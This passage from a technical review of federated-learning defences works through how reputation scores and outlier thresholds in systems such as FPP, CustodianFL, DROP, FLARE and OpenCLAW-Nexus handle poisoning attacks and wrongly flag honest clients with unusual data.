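FPP also uses its record of bad rounds inefficiently if attacks are consistent. Suppose exactly one of the 12 clients is an attacker, it poisons every round it joins, and the test makes no mistakes. The server could find the attacker by looking for the client that was present in every bad round and absent from every good one. An honest client has a 45 percent chance of matching the attacker's attendance in any one round, so the chance that any of the 11 honest clients matches it in all of the first six rounds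 is below 10 percent. FPP would need at least 18 flagged rounds to bring the attacker down to 0.05.

FedGT applies the same reasoning within a single round. Xhemrishi and colleagues design its overlapping groups using the mathematics of error-correcting codes, and allow for wrong test results. FPP is slower, but its reputation system can tolerate occasional false flags, and it avoids the loss of privacy that comes with testing smaller groups.

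### The experiments

Assumpcao and Villas ran each of the 12 clients in its own software container and trained a small neural network on synthetic data from LEAF, a benchmark for federated learning. Each example had ten numerical features and belonged to one of six classes. In the attack tests, one client sent either random noise or its real update in reverse. They compared FPP with federated averaging, with Power-of-Choice (the method FPP builds on, which selects clients with high losses), and with two robust ways of combining updates, the median and the trimmed mean.

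| Method | Accuracy without an attacker | Accuracy with one client sending noise |
|---|---|---|
| FPP | about 80% | about 80% |
| Federated averaging | about 80% | training failed |
| Power-of-Choice | about 80% | training failed |
| Trimmed mean | about 60% | about 80% |
| Median | about 60% | about 60% |

Results were similar with reversed updates. FPP clearly protected the model, but so did the trimmed mean. FPP's advantage is that it works with secure aggregation. Strangely, the trimmed mean did better with an attacker than without one, and Assumpcao and Villas don't explain why. They report no spread over repeated runs, so random variation could be part of the reason.

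The attacker's reputation ended around 0.05, and no honest client's was below 0.85. This agrees with the estimate that honest clients recover when there is only one attacker. The accuracy results don't show how much the reputations helped, however, because the paper didn't test restoring models without them. Restoring alone might also have reached 80 percent, but more slowly. Assumpcao and Villas observe that the accuracy curve became smoother as training went on, which suggests that the attacker was taking part less often.

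The FPP paper chooses the tolerance, penalty and recovery rates by searching over possible values, and leaves backdoor attacks to future work. A larger experiment with 345 clients had no attackers and tested only how fast the model learned.

The RPP experiments did include attackers, but only three in a group of 345. In each of 300 rounds, 32 clients evaluated the model and seven trained it. RPP reached about 80 percent accuracy under strong noise, while federated averaging, Power-of-Choice and the trimmed mean all failed. The trimmed mean's failure is hard to explain, because it dropped the two highest and two lowest of the seven values, and all three attackers would almost never have trained in the same round.

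RPP's penalties grow when a client has several bad rounds in a row. A severe penalty multiplies the client's reputation by 0.85 the first time, 0.85² the second and 0.85³ the third. Eight severe penalties in a row reduce it to 0.003, which would take 36 penalties under FPP.

| Attack on RPP | Lowest honest reputation | Lowest attacker reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Medium noise | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Strong noise | 0.85 | 0.003 |
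| Reversed updates | 0.61 | 0.38 |

The gap was much smaller with reversed updates. Assumpção and Villas explain that honest clients can take a long time to regain reputation if they often trained with attackers, and that attackers lose reputation less often once the server rarely selects them. With seven of 345 clients training per round, a client trains about six times in 300 rounds on average, so it has few chances to lose or regain reputation. The table gives only the lowest of the three attackers' reputations, so the other two could have been higher than those of some honest clients.

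## Honest clients that are flagged by mistake

Every system covered so far can flag an honest client, and FPP penalises honest clients by design. Some of these flags happen by chance and affect any client occasionally. Others come from a client's unusual data and can recur in every round. A single false flag rate averages the two kinds, so it can be low even when one client, such as a hospital, has lost all its influence on the model.

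### One threshold for every client

It is easier to calculate how often honest clients are flagged by chance than how often they are flagged for other reasons. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector, now called CustodianFL, that scores each client by the distance between its model and the previous global model. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the round's scores and removes every client whose score exceeds μ + λσ, where λ sets how many standard deviations above the mean a client may lie. The same calculation works for any score, including loss.

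If all scores follow one normal distribution (a bell curve), there is an upper limit on the chance that the server flags a given honest client in a given round:

chance of a false flag ≤ e^(−λ²/2) / (λ × √(2π))

For λ = 3, the upper limit on the chance that an honest client's score is flagged is 0.148 percent, and the exact chance is 0.135 percent. One hundred honest clients produce 10,000 scores in 100 rounds, so the server would raise 13 or 14 false flags on average. Each client would have a 13 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

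These figures hold only if honest clients differ only by chance. Han and colleagues assume in their proof that the difference between a client's model and the global model averages zero, so no honest client is consistently further from the global model than the rest. For non-IID data, they appeal to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities are roughly normally distributed. The theorem may explain why one client's scores are roughly normally distributed across rounds, but it doesn't imply that every client's scores have the same mean.

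Suppose the server flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, and a hospital's score is usually two above it but varies by one standard deviation between rounds. The server would flag this hospital in about 16 of every 100 rounds, more often than 100 ordinary clients combined. If the hospital's score were usually three standard deviations above the mean, the server would flag it in half of all rounds.

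If the score is a measured accuracy, small clients are also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because accuracy varies more by chance when there are few test examples. Using the same threshold for every client therefore places most of the flags caused by chance on the clients with the fewest examples.

A detector can flag more honest clients than attackers, as in the first section's example with five attackers among 100 clients. If there were only one attacker, about 86 percent of the flagged clients would be honest. With five attackers, perfect detection would hardly help, because it would catch only one more attacker than the four already flagged. Cutting the false flag rate from 5 to 1 percent would help more, reducing the honest share of flagged clients from more than half to 19 percent.

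### Three standard deviations among ten clients

In a small group, a limit of three standard deviations may flag nobody, because an extreme score raises the mean and the standard deviation that the server compares it with. If the server estimates σ as Han and colleagues do, no score among n clients can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. For ten clients, their default number, this maximum is 2.85, so a rule with λ = 3 would never remove anyone, however extreme the attack.

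Several attackers can also make one another harder to detect. If six honest clients score 1 and four attackers score 5, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 2.07, so the attackers are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If all four attackers had the same higher score, this figure would stay at 1.16, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion to their distance from the mean.

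Han and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 3 with 40 percent of clients malicious. The lowest value worked best, and they used it in their later experiments. But if honest clients' scores are normally distributed, a threshold half a standard deviation above the mean would remove about 31 percent of them in a round without attackers. In the example with four attackers, it would remove no honest clients, because the attackers pull the mean far above every honest score.

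The measure that Han and colleagues used to choose λ understates false flags. It divides the number of correctly flagged malicious submissions by the sum of that number, the number of false flags and the total number of malicious submissions, so a perfect detector scores 0.5. Their test had 400 malicious and 600 honest submissions. A detector that caught all 400 but also flagged 89 honest ones would score 0.45, close to perfect, despite a false flag rate of 15 percent. CustodianFL scored 0.5 under one attack, which sent random weights, so it made no mistakes there. But every round of that test included attackers, so it could not show how well the threshold works in rounds without them.

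### Faulty clients in digital pathology

In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) report false flag rates for both malicious clients and clients with faulty images. They randomly split 100,000 images of colorectal tissue into training and test sets and divided the training images equally among ten clients. The model learned to distinguish nine kinds of tissue over 12 rounds. Malicious clients added noise to their updates or reversed them. Unreliable clients trained honestly on images with simulated artefacts, such as grease spots or blood cells covering the tissue.

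The server compares the directions of the clients' models and gives each client an outlier factor, similar to the Local Outlier Factor in BaFFLe but with all other clients as neighbours. It then sorts the factors, finds the largest gap between two successive values, and excludes every client whose factor is above it. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess how many clients are faulty.

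In one set of runs, three clients malfunctioned in every round. In another, four clients each had a 75 percent chance of malfunctioning in each round.

| Malfunction | Three every round: detected | Three every round: honest flagged | Varying number: detected | Varying number: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Reversed updates | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
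| Image artefacts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 0.6% | 98% | 4% |

For comparison, Konstantin and colleagues set Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, to exclude three clients per round. It made no mistakes when exactly three clients malfunctioned, but flagged 7 to 10 percent of honest updates when the number varied. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because fewer than three clients malfunction in about 26 percent of rounds, and excluding three then removes at least one honest client.

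The largest-gap rule has a similar weakness. Whenever clients' outlier factors differ, some gap is the largest, so the rule as described always excludes at least one client. If five honest clients had factors of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.02 and 1.03, the server would exclude the last two. With ten clients and no malfunction, the false flag rate is at least 10 percent, and one hospital with slightly unusual images could receive all the false flags. This weakness could hardly be seen in these tests because almost every round included a malfunction. With four clients malfunctioning 75 percent of the time, only one round in 256 has no malfunction, and the runs with three faulty clients had no such rounds.

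The random split also meant that no honest client had unusual data. Konstantin and colleagues call their dataset homogeneous and name uneven data as the next case to explore. Their results are good evidence that a server can separate spoiled images from ordinary ones when every honest hospital sees similar tissue, but they don't show whether it could distinguish spoiled images from those of a hospital with a rare patient group or a different staining method.

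### When honest clients differ

Defences can misclassify underrepresented clients as adversaries, according to a 2023 paper by Touat and Bouchenak cited in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025). Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer also worked in 2023 on attack detection that treats minorities fairly.

Later tests give more evidence on missed attackers than on false flags. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested their defence and seven others against backdoors with increasingly uneven data. DROP sorts each round's updates into two clusters, treats the smaller one as suspect, and retrains the global model on synthetic data to remove whatever the clustering missed. FLAME, one of the other defences, filters unusual updates and shrinks large ones.

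The researchers controlled the unevenness with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a dataset at random. A smaller value of its parameter, α, makes the split more uneven. At α = 100, a client's share of a class is typically about 10 percent above or below an even share. At α = 1, the typical difference is about as large as the even share itself. Twenty percent of clients were malicious. In the table, "backdoor success" is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor worked.

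| Split | FLAME: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | DROP: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | DROP: backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | DROP: backdoor success, EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 84.9% | 76.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| α = 100 | 82.3% | 72.4% | 80.6% | 1.8% |
| α = 10 | 10.0% | 73.1% | 93.0% | 4.8% |
| α = 1 | 59.4% | 69.3% | 88.7% | 16.5% |

DROP continued to work fairly well on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On CIFAR-10, it failed as soon as the split was slightly uneven. Syros and colleagues explain that the server cannot tell whether an update looks different because of an attack or because of the client's data. DROP's failure after such a small change also suggests that its good result with an even split was fragile.

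FLAME's accuracy of 10 percent on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing among ten classes. A defence can therefore keep the model from learning anything from honest clients, but this accuracy doesn't measure how often honest clients are flagged by mistake. Syros and colleagues attribute FLAME's failures to learn to overly aggressive shrinking of updates, which can happen even if the server excludes nobody.

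DROP doesn't report how many honest clients its clustering flagged. Because the server always forms exactly two clusters, it must flag at least one client in every round, as SafeFL's median rule does. Yet overall accuracy hardly fell. DROPlet, a lighter version without the retraining, reached 86.6 percent on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, compared with 86.3 percent without a defence. Perhaps it flagged few honest clients, or the other clients had enough similar images to replace what it excluded.

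Clustering can also flag every honest client in a round when attackers happen to outnumber them, because the server flags the smaller cluster. If 40 of 100 clients are hostile and the server draws 20 per round, this happens in about 10 percent of rounds. Syros and colleagues put the chance at about a third, but they appear to have misapplied a standard probability bound.

### What common test splits leave out

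*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers on defences ran their experiments. About half used evenly distributed data. In these experiments, no honest client has unusual data, so only bad luck or a badly chosen threshold can cause a false flag.

Experiments that split the data unevenly can also fail to show honest clients being flagged. Khan and colleagues examined the group split, which Fang, Cao and colleagues introduced and SafeFL's experiments used for four of their five datasets. With 100 clients, ten classes and half of each class's images assigned to its own group, a client holds about 250 images of its group's class and 28 of each other class. But about nine other clients in its group have nearly the same mix, so a detector that looks for isolated clients will not flag it. Nearly all clients also hold about 500 images and have examples of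 every class.

A Dirichlet split gives clients different amounts of data and different numbers of classes. Khan and colleagues found that it resembles naturally divided data more closely than the group split does. They tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with both splits. At the most uneven settings and without an attack, accuracy was 84 percent with the group split and 86 percent with the Dirichlet split. Under the same attack, it fell to 75 percent with the group split and 59 percent with the Dirichlet split. These results show how much better a defence can look under one split than another, though they don't measure false flags because the trimmed mean doesn't flag clients. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie further apart in a Dirichlet split, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish.

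The difference matters for the results in earlier sections. SafeFL's highest false flag rate came on FEMNIST, its only dataset without the group split, but one dataset is not enough to show that the split was responsible. Syros and colleagues used a Dirichlet split but went no lower than α = 1, whereas Khan and colleagues tested from 0.5 down to 0.1.

Only two of the 50 reviewed papers (4 percent) reported results for individual clients. A global average can hide large losses in accuracy for a few clients. For example, if the server wrongly excludes five of 100 clients and the model's accuracy on their data falls from 85 to 45 percent, but stays the same for the other 95, the average falls by only two percentage points. To expose such cases, researchers would need to report how often each honest client was flagged and how accurate the final model was on that client's data. They would also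 need to test the defence without any attackers.

### What a false flag costs

The hospital example from the first section shows how wrongly excluding a client can look like a success. With all three hospitals, the model settles at w = 1.6. If the server excludes hospital A, which has unusual patients and only a tenth of the records, the model settles at w = 1.33.

| Loss | A included | A excluded |
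|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5.76 | 7.11 |
| Hospital B | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Hospital C | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Average over B's and C's records | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Average over all records | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The model is now worse overall. But the average loss among the hospitals still taking part has fallen by about a quarter, so if the server looks only at them, the exclusion appears to have worked. Hospital A also looks more suspicious than before. Its loss was 16 times C's while it took part and is now 64 times C's, so any rule that compares the hospitals will be even more likely to flag it again.

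If A keeps using the model, the harm falls on the patients. Taik and colleagues warn that clients serving minority populations often have little data and few computing resources, which already puts them at risk of exclusion. The server usually cannot check whether it flags mainly such clients, because it has no demographic information. Knowing which clients were excluded would not be enough either, because one client can hold data from several demographic groups, as Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*.

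A flagged organisation may also lose money, because some projects reward clients according to their contribution, and a server that discards an update may count the contribution as zero. If the other members learn of the flag, they may mistake the organisation for an attacker, and its reputation may suffer.

CustodianFL gives clients limited protection against an unfair server. The server can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the detection as specified, without revealing other clients' models or its thresholds. Producing a proof took 33 seconds for a small network and 100 seconds for a larger one, and checking it took three milliseconds. To keep the computation manageable, the proof covers only one layer of the network, which has 7,936 of the small network's 1.2 million parameters. A wrongly flagged hospital could use the proof to confirm that the server had followed its rule,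 but not to find out whether the rule suits the hospital's data.

### A threshold for each client

The most direct remedy for lasting differences between clients is to compare each client with its own past scores. For the hospital whose score usually lies two standard deviations above the mean across clients, the detector would use the hospital's own mean and standard deviation, and the chance of a false flag would return to 0.135 percent per round.

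The server needs a long history of a client's readings to estimate their mean and standard deviation accurately. If it uses only five earlier readings, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false flag rate of about 2.6 percent, roughly 19 times the intended rate. With 20 readings, the rate is still about 0.4 percent. These figures assume that the client's readings vary around a fixed level, but losses normally fall during training.

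A false flag rate of zero means little without the miss rate, since a detector that never flags anyone also achieves it. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, an earlier defence in which the server predicts each client's next update from the client's previous update and the change in the global model. The server then groups the clients by how wrong the predictions have been over recent rounds, and removes the group with the larger errors. On FEMNIST, with 60 attackers among 300 clients, FLDetector flagged no honest clients but missed every attacker. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every attacker and no honest clients.

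Khan and colleagues designed an attack in which each malicious client sends roughly the update that the server expects from it, plus a small harmful change. They report that the server missed attackers and also flagged honest clients. The attackers probably matched the server's predictions more closely than the honest clients did, which made the honest clients look suspicious by comparison.

### Comparison with similar clients

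A server with little history could compare a children's hospital with other children's hospitals instead of with every client. In cross-silo projects, the organisations' public descriptions may be enough to form such groups. In other projects, the server would have to infer the groups from the updates. Attackers could then form their own group by sending similar updates, and the server may be unable to distinguish them from hospitals that have the same rare patients.

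Konstantin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that faulty and malicious clients act independently. Agreement between clients is then a sign of honesty, and even a minority of honest clients can support one another. The assumption is reasonable for broken scanners but much less so for attackers, who can easily coordinate.

Anomalies are also harder to test for in smaller groups. In a group of five, no score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so the server must use a lower limit or leave the tested client out of the calculation. If it leaves the client out, it has only four scores to estimate what is normal. This remedy does not help a hospital with no similar client, although such a hospital needs it most.

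### Several flags before action

If flags in different rounds are independent, the server is much less likely to act against an honest client by chance when it waits for repeated flags, such as at least three in ten rounds.

| Client | Chance of a flag per round | Chance of three or more in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest client, strict threshold | 0.135% | 0.00003% |
| Ordinary honest client, looser threshold | 5% | 1.2% |
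| Honest client two standard deviations high | 16% | 20% |
| Honest client three standard deviations high | 50% | 95% |
| Attacker | 90% | over 99.9% |

Clients with unusual data still face a high risk of being penalized by mistake, although ordinary clients are almost safe. If the server checked ten separate blocks of ten rounds, the client two standard deviations high would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one penalty. The overall rate of false flags would have dropped sharply, but almost all the remaining ones would fall on unusual clients.

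DROP's penalty score, described in the next section, builds on the same idea. Syros and colleagues intend it to spare honest clients that the clustering flags only occasionally. However, it lets an attacker take part in at least two more rounds than immediate exclusion would. That may be acceptable if each harmful update does little damage, but a backdoor that needs only one strong update will already be in the model by the time the attacker is excluded.

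### A second check after the first alarm

CustodianFL tries to avoid flagging honest clients in clean rounds by applying its strict test, the distance threshold, only when a first check finds a suspicious model. The server first measures how similar the direction of each client's model is to the directions of the previous global model and the client's own previous model. If either similarity is below a limit for any client, the server then applies the distance threshold to every client in the round.

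With four attackers among ten clients and a similarity limit of 0.5, the first stage succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. Han and colleagues don't give a separate false alarm rate for clean rounds. A single honest client can cause a false alarm, so the risk grows with the number of clients. If each client independently had a 1 percent chance of causing one, false alarms would occur in about 10 percent of clean rounds with ten clients and 63 percent with 100. The second stage flags about 31 percent of honest clients when there is no attack, so an average of about 3 percent of clients would be wrongly flagged per clean round with ten clients and 20 percent with 100.

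The two stages therefore help a small group considerably. They help much less if one honest client's model always differs from the global model. Failing either comparison starts the second stage, so this client would start it in every round and expose the others to it, even if its model stayed close to its own earlier models. The server also runs the second stage in the first round, when it has no earlier models to compare.

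A second check protects honest clients better if it examines only the suspects and uses different evidence. In the earlier example of five attackers among 100 clients, if the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the server would flag on average 3.2 attackers and only 0.24 honest clients. About one flagged client in 14 would then be honest, instead of more than one in two. But if both checks measure distance from the global model, the second will clear hardly any of the unusual clients that failed the first. Testing a suspect's model on data from similar clients would provide more independent evidence. In a project with a dozen hospitals, someone could also call the flagged hospital and ask whether its scanner or its patients had changed.

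## Reputation scores that fall and recover: DROP, FLARE and related systems, 2025 to 2026

Several recent systems gather evidence about each client over multiple rounds by keeping a score that worsens after a suspicious round and recovers after normal ones. The score determines how much influence the client has. A single flag is weak evidence because, when attackers are rare, many flagged clients are honest. A score lets an honest client recover from a false flag, but one round of good behavior isn't enough for an attacker to clear its record.

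The four main systems in this section differ in what they base the score on and how quickly it recovers. Only OpenCLAW-Nexus uses accuracy. DROP, FLARE and a framework for industrial devices compare updates, but a server could apply their rules for losing and regaining trust to clients flagged on accuracy or loss.

### DROP's penalty score

Syros and colleagues added a penalty score, which they call activity monitoring, to limit the damage in rounds where attackers outnumber honest clients and DROP's clustering flags the wrong group. Every client starts with a score of zero, and the server updates it after each clustering:

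if flagged: new score = old score + p

otherwise: new score = max(0, old score − r)

The server chooses p and r. It immediately leaves a suspect update out of the average, whatever the client's score. The score determines whether the server also leaves out a client that lands in the benign group. According to the text, the server leaves out any such client whose score is above zero, but the printed algorithm excludes only those whose score has reached a ban threshold. Syros and colleagues also mention a permanent ban as an option.

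Suppose p = 3 and r = 1, and the server follows the stricter rule in the text. A client flagged in round 10 has a score of 3. If it then passes every round, its score falls to 2, 1 and 0, and its updates count again from round 13. A second flag in round 11 would raise the score to 6 and delay its return to round 17. In FL-LTD, a new flag only resets the counter to its fixed starting value. DROP's score has no upper limit, so a hospital whose scanner was faulty for 20 rounds would need 60 clean rounds to return.

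With a ban threshold of 6, a client flagged once would be excluded only from that round. This penalizes honest clients less, but an attacker with one recent flag could still contribute in any round where the clustering failed to detect it.

The score can't fall below zero because a client could otherwise build up credit for good behavior. After 30 clean rounds it would have a score of −30, and the server could flag it ten times in a row without its score rising above zero. During that time, the score wouldn't block any harmful updates that the clustering missed. The cap of 1 that Assumpcao and Villas put on reputation in FPP serves the same purpose.

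The score gives good protection when attackers outnumber honest clients in a round, provided the server has flagged the attackers recently. The clustering puts the attackers in the benign group, but their scores keep them out of the average. The clustering also flags all the honest clients, so there may be no updates left to average, and the printed algorithm has no rule for this case. The honest clients' new penalties also carry over into later rounds.

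The best evidence for the score comes from DROPlet, which uses only the clustering and the score. With 40 percent of clients malicious, the backdoor worked on less than 1 percent of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, compared with more than 99 percent under Multi-Krum. But DROPlet failed on CINIC-10, a larger image set with the same ten classes, where the backdoor worked 99.7 percent of the time. The random selection of clients can't easily explain this failure, because attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 7 percent of rounds on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. These tests don't separate the score's effect from the clustering's.

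A reputation score only adds up the flags that a detector raises, so an attacker that DROPlet's clustering never flags keeps a perfect record, however long the server monitors it. When attackers on CIFAR-10 halved their share of poisoned examples from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, the backdoor's success rate under DROPlet rose from 0.1 to 91 percent. On EMNIST, a slightly uneven split of the data (α = 100) raised the success rate from 1.5 to 86 percent.

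*FedTrident* (2026), a system for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road conditions, gives each vehicle a similar rating that rises after good rounds and falls after bad ones. The server permanently blacklists a vehicle whose rating falls below a minimum. Under the printed formula, however, a rating can never fall below the minimum, so the server presumably blacklists a vehicle when its rating reaches the minimum.

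### FLARE's three component scores

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) bases each client's reputation on three measurements: performance consistency, statistical anomaly and temporal behaviour. NVIDIA's federated learning software and an older poisoning defence tested by Syros and colleagues are also called FLARE.

Despite its name, performance consistency compares updates and doesn't measure accuracy or loss:

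new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × similarity

The similarity is 1 if the client's update points in the same direction as the average of its earlier updates, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. If a client with a value of 0.8 suddenly reverses its update, so that the similarity is −0.8, its value falls to 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. But a client that has sent reversed updates since the first round can score well, because it is consistent with its own past. In discussing their results, Younesi and colleagues describe this component as monitoring how an update affects performance on held-out data, but the formula includes no such test.

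The statistical anomaly score compares the client with the others in the same round. It is 1 if the client's distance d from the average update is at most 2.5, and e^(−0.5 × (d − 2.5)) if d is larger. A distance of 4.5 gives a score of 0.37. The distance is computed by dividing the difference in each parameter by that parameter's usual spread, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. With hundreds of thousands of parameters, even an ordinary client would have a distance in the hundreds and a score of practically zero.

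The actual program must therefore scale the distance differently. If it averages over the parameters instead of summing, and estimates the spread from the ten updates in the round, the limit from the previous section applies. No client could then have a distance above 2.85, and the anomaly score could never fall below 0.84.

Temporal behaviour covers how often a client takes part and how steady its response times are:

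value = 0.7 × participation rate + 0.3 / (1 + variance of response times)

An attacker with a fast, reliable connection can get the maximum score here, but a rural clinic with a poor connection can't. The participation rate also needs a careful definition. If the server selects ten of 100 clients per round and calculates the rate over all rounds, an honest client that accepts every invitation has a rate of only about 10 percent.

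The reputation is a weighted average of the three values. The server adjusts the weights every round, giving more weight to whichever value varies most between clients and best separates trusted clients from suspicious ones. It also gives consistency more weight late in training, when honest updates should vary less.

### The moving threshold and the three classes

FLARE's threshold depends on how stable the global model is and how many clients look suspicious:

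threshold = 0.5 + 0.4 × stability − 0.5 × share of suspicious clients

A client is trusted if its reputation is at or above the threshold, untrusted if below half the threshold, and suspicious in between. Trusted clients have a weight of 1, suspicious clients have a weight equal to their reputation divided by the threshold, and the server excludes untrusted clients. The printed aggregation formula, however, multiplies every remaining client's update by its reputation and its number of examples. The server also shrinks large updates to the median size, so an attacker can't make up for a reduced weight by sending a larger update, as it can under FL-LTD.

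Suppose stability runs from 0 to 1. A client with a reputation of 0.6 is trusted at the start of training, when the threshold is 0.5. Once the model is fully stable and no client looks suspicious, the threshold is 0.9, and the same client, still with a reputation of 0.6, is classed as suspicious and given a weight of 0.67.

The last term lowers the threshold during an attack so that the server doesn't exclude too many clients, but this can help a group of attackers. Suppose the same ten clients take part in every round, stability is 0.5, and four of them are attackers with a steady reputation of 0.3. With no suspicious clients, the threshold is 0.7 and the cut-off for exclusion is 0.35. All four attackers fall below it, so the server counts 40 percent of clients as suspicious and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The cut-off drops to 0.25, and all four attackers are back in the average with a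 weight of 0.6. In the next round, none of them is below 0.25, so the threshold returns to 0.7 and the server excludes them again, which means the attackers would contribute every second round.

### How reputation recovers in FLARE

The recovery rule adds 0.05 to a client's reputation after good behaviour, up to a maximum of 1, and subtracts 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, down to a minimum of 0. A client at 0.80 that has one bad round falls to 0.65 and needs three good rounds to return to 0.80. Its reputation falls in the long run only if more than a quarter of its rounds are bad, because 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75 × 0.05. DROP has the same break-even point if p is three times r.

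The printed algorithm works differently. For clients that take part in a round, it recalculates the reputation from the three components, which overwrites any earlier gain or loss from the recovery rule. It then applies the rule to all clients, including those that didn't take part. Each round, an idle client above the exclusion cut-off gains 0.05 and an idle client below it loses 0.15. A client excluded at 0.30 would therefore reach zero two rounds later.

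In the experiments, the server drew clients only from those that met the reputation threshold. If it followed the algorithm as printed, an excluded client could not take part again, so it could never improve its reputation. The client would be permanently blocked, although Younesi and colleagues want temporarily unreliable clients to be able to recover their reputation. Their published code may differ from the printed algorithm.

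### FLARE's results with 100 clients

Younesi and colleagues trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each of 200 rounds. They ran each setting five times. The table shows the global model's accuracy when 20 percent of clients were malicious.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
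| Alternating: honest 70% of the time | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

In the ALIE attack ("a little is enough"), colluding attackers estimate how much honest updates vary, then send harmful updates that stay within that range. Statistical mimicry mixes an honest update with an imitation of the other clients' updates and a small push in a fixed direction. FLARE handled the two cruder attacks well but failed against ALIE on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both attacks that did serious damage were designed to avoid looking suspicious in any single round, so they gave FLARE little evidence for lowering a client's reputation.

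The recovery rule seems to help against alternating attackers, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.0 to 80.2 percent when Younesi and colleagues removed what they call reputation decay. But accuracy also fell, to 82.9 percent, when they removed the noise that clients add to protect their privacy. Such noise normally makes a model worse, so this result makes the comparison harder to trust.

Younesi and colleagues don't report how many honest clients FLARE wrongly penalised. They present a table of F1 scores as evidence of detection quality, but the scores probably measure how well the global model classifies images. The table includes a score of 0.958 on MNIST with no attackers to detect, and under ALIE and statistical mimicry, five of the six F1 scores are identical to the model's accuracy in the table above it.

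A footnote does give an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting malicious clients, from 20-round tests used to tune the component weights. If 20 of 100 clients were malicious, a system with that score could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to about 4 percent of the honest ones. The score also doesn't show whether the same few clients were wrongly flagged each time.

### OpenCLAW-Nexus and Beta reputation

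*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy to judge each client. The system has no central server, so at least three other participants act as evaluators. Each tests whether adding the client's update improves the model's accuracy on a separate part of a public set of labelled images. The majority verdict is 1 if the update helps and 0 if it doesn't.

The reputation depends on two running totals, α for good verdicts and β for bad ones. Both start at 1. After each verdict:

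new α = 0.95 × old α + verdict

new β = 0.95 × old β + (1 − verdict)

reputation = α / (α + β)

The ageing factor, 0.95, gradually reduces the importance of old verdicts. Without it, the reputation would be a standard estimate of the chance that the client's next verdict is good, based on the beta distribution that gives the method its name. Suppose a new client gets two good verdicts and then a bad one:

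| Round | Verdict | α | β | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | good | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 2 | good | 2.85 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 3 | bad | 2.71 | 1.86 | 0.59 |

The bad verdict lowers this client's reputation by 0.17 because there is little other evidence about it. As verdicts accumulate, the sum of α and β approaches 20, and each new verdict matters less. A client with a long, perfect record would fall only from 1 to 0.95 after one bad verdict. It would take 14 harmful updates in a row to bring its reputation below 0.5, where a newcomer starts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build up a reputation before attacking, and say the ageing factor gives only partial protection.

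Newcomers start at 0.5, so a client with a reputation of 0.2 would benefit from leaving and returning under a new name. Jia and colleagues discourage this by barring new identities from some coordinating and voting roles for 100 cycles. They also restrict clients with too few verdicts. FLARE instead assumes that clients can't forge identities, which is reasonable for a group of known hospitals.

Testing accuracy measures what an operator cares about more directly than comparing updates does, but an honest hospital with rare patients can still fail a test on public images. Adding evaluators wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake each time. A single update among 100 also changes the model very little, so with 5,000 public images divided among at least three evaluators, each vote may depend on a handful of images.

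Jia and colleagues assume that an evaluator is wrong 15 percent of the time. If three evaluators erred independently, the majority would be wrong in about 6 percent of cases. Because the evaluators share test conditions and software, their errors may coincide, so Jia and colleagues allow for the majority being wrong in up to 17 percent of cases.

In the experiments, 100 of 200 clients trained in each of 100 rounds on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images. Honest clients' reputations rose above 0.85 and unreliable clients' fell below 0.40, with the two groups clearly separated after about 50 rounds. The unreliable clients reportedly failed 40 percent of the time, but under the formula above that should leave their reputations above 0.5, so they probably failed more often than stated.

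Even after the separation, an unreliable client with a reputation of 0.40 has nearly half the weight of an honest one at 0.85, if both hold the same number of examples. Jia and colleagues also show that the middle halves of the two groups' reputation scores no longer overlap after round 55. This comparison leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of honest clients, where a client with unusual data would most likely be.

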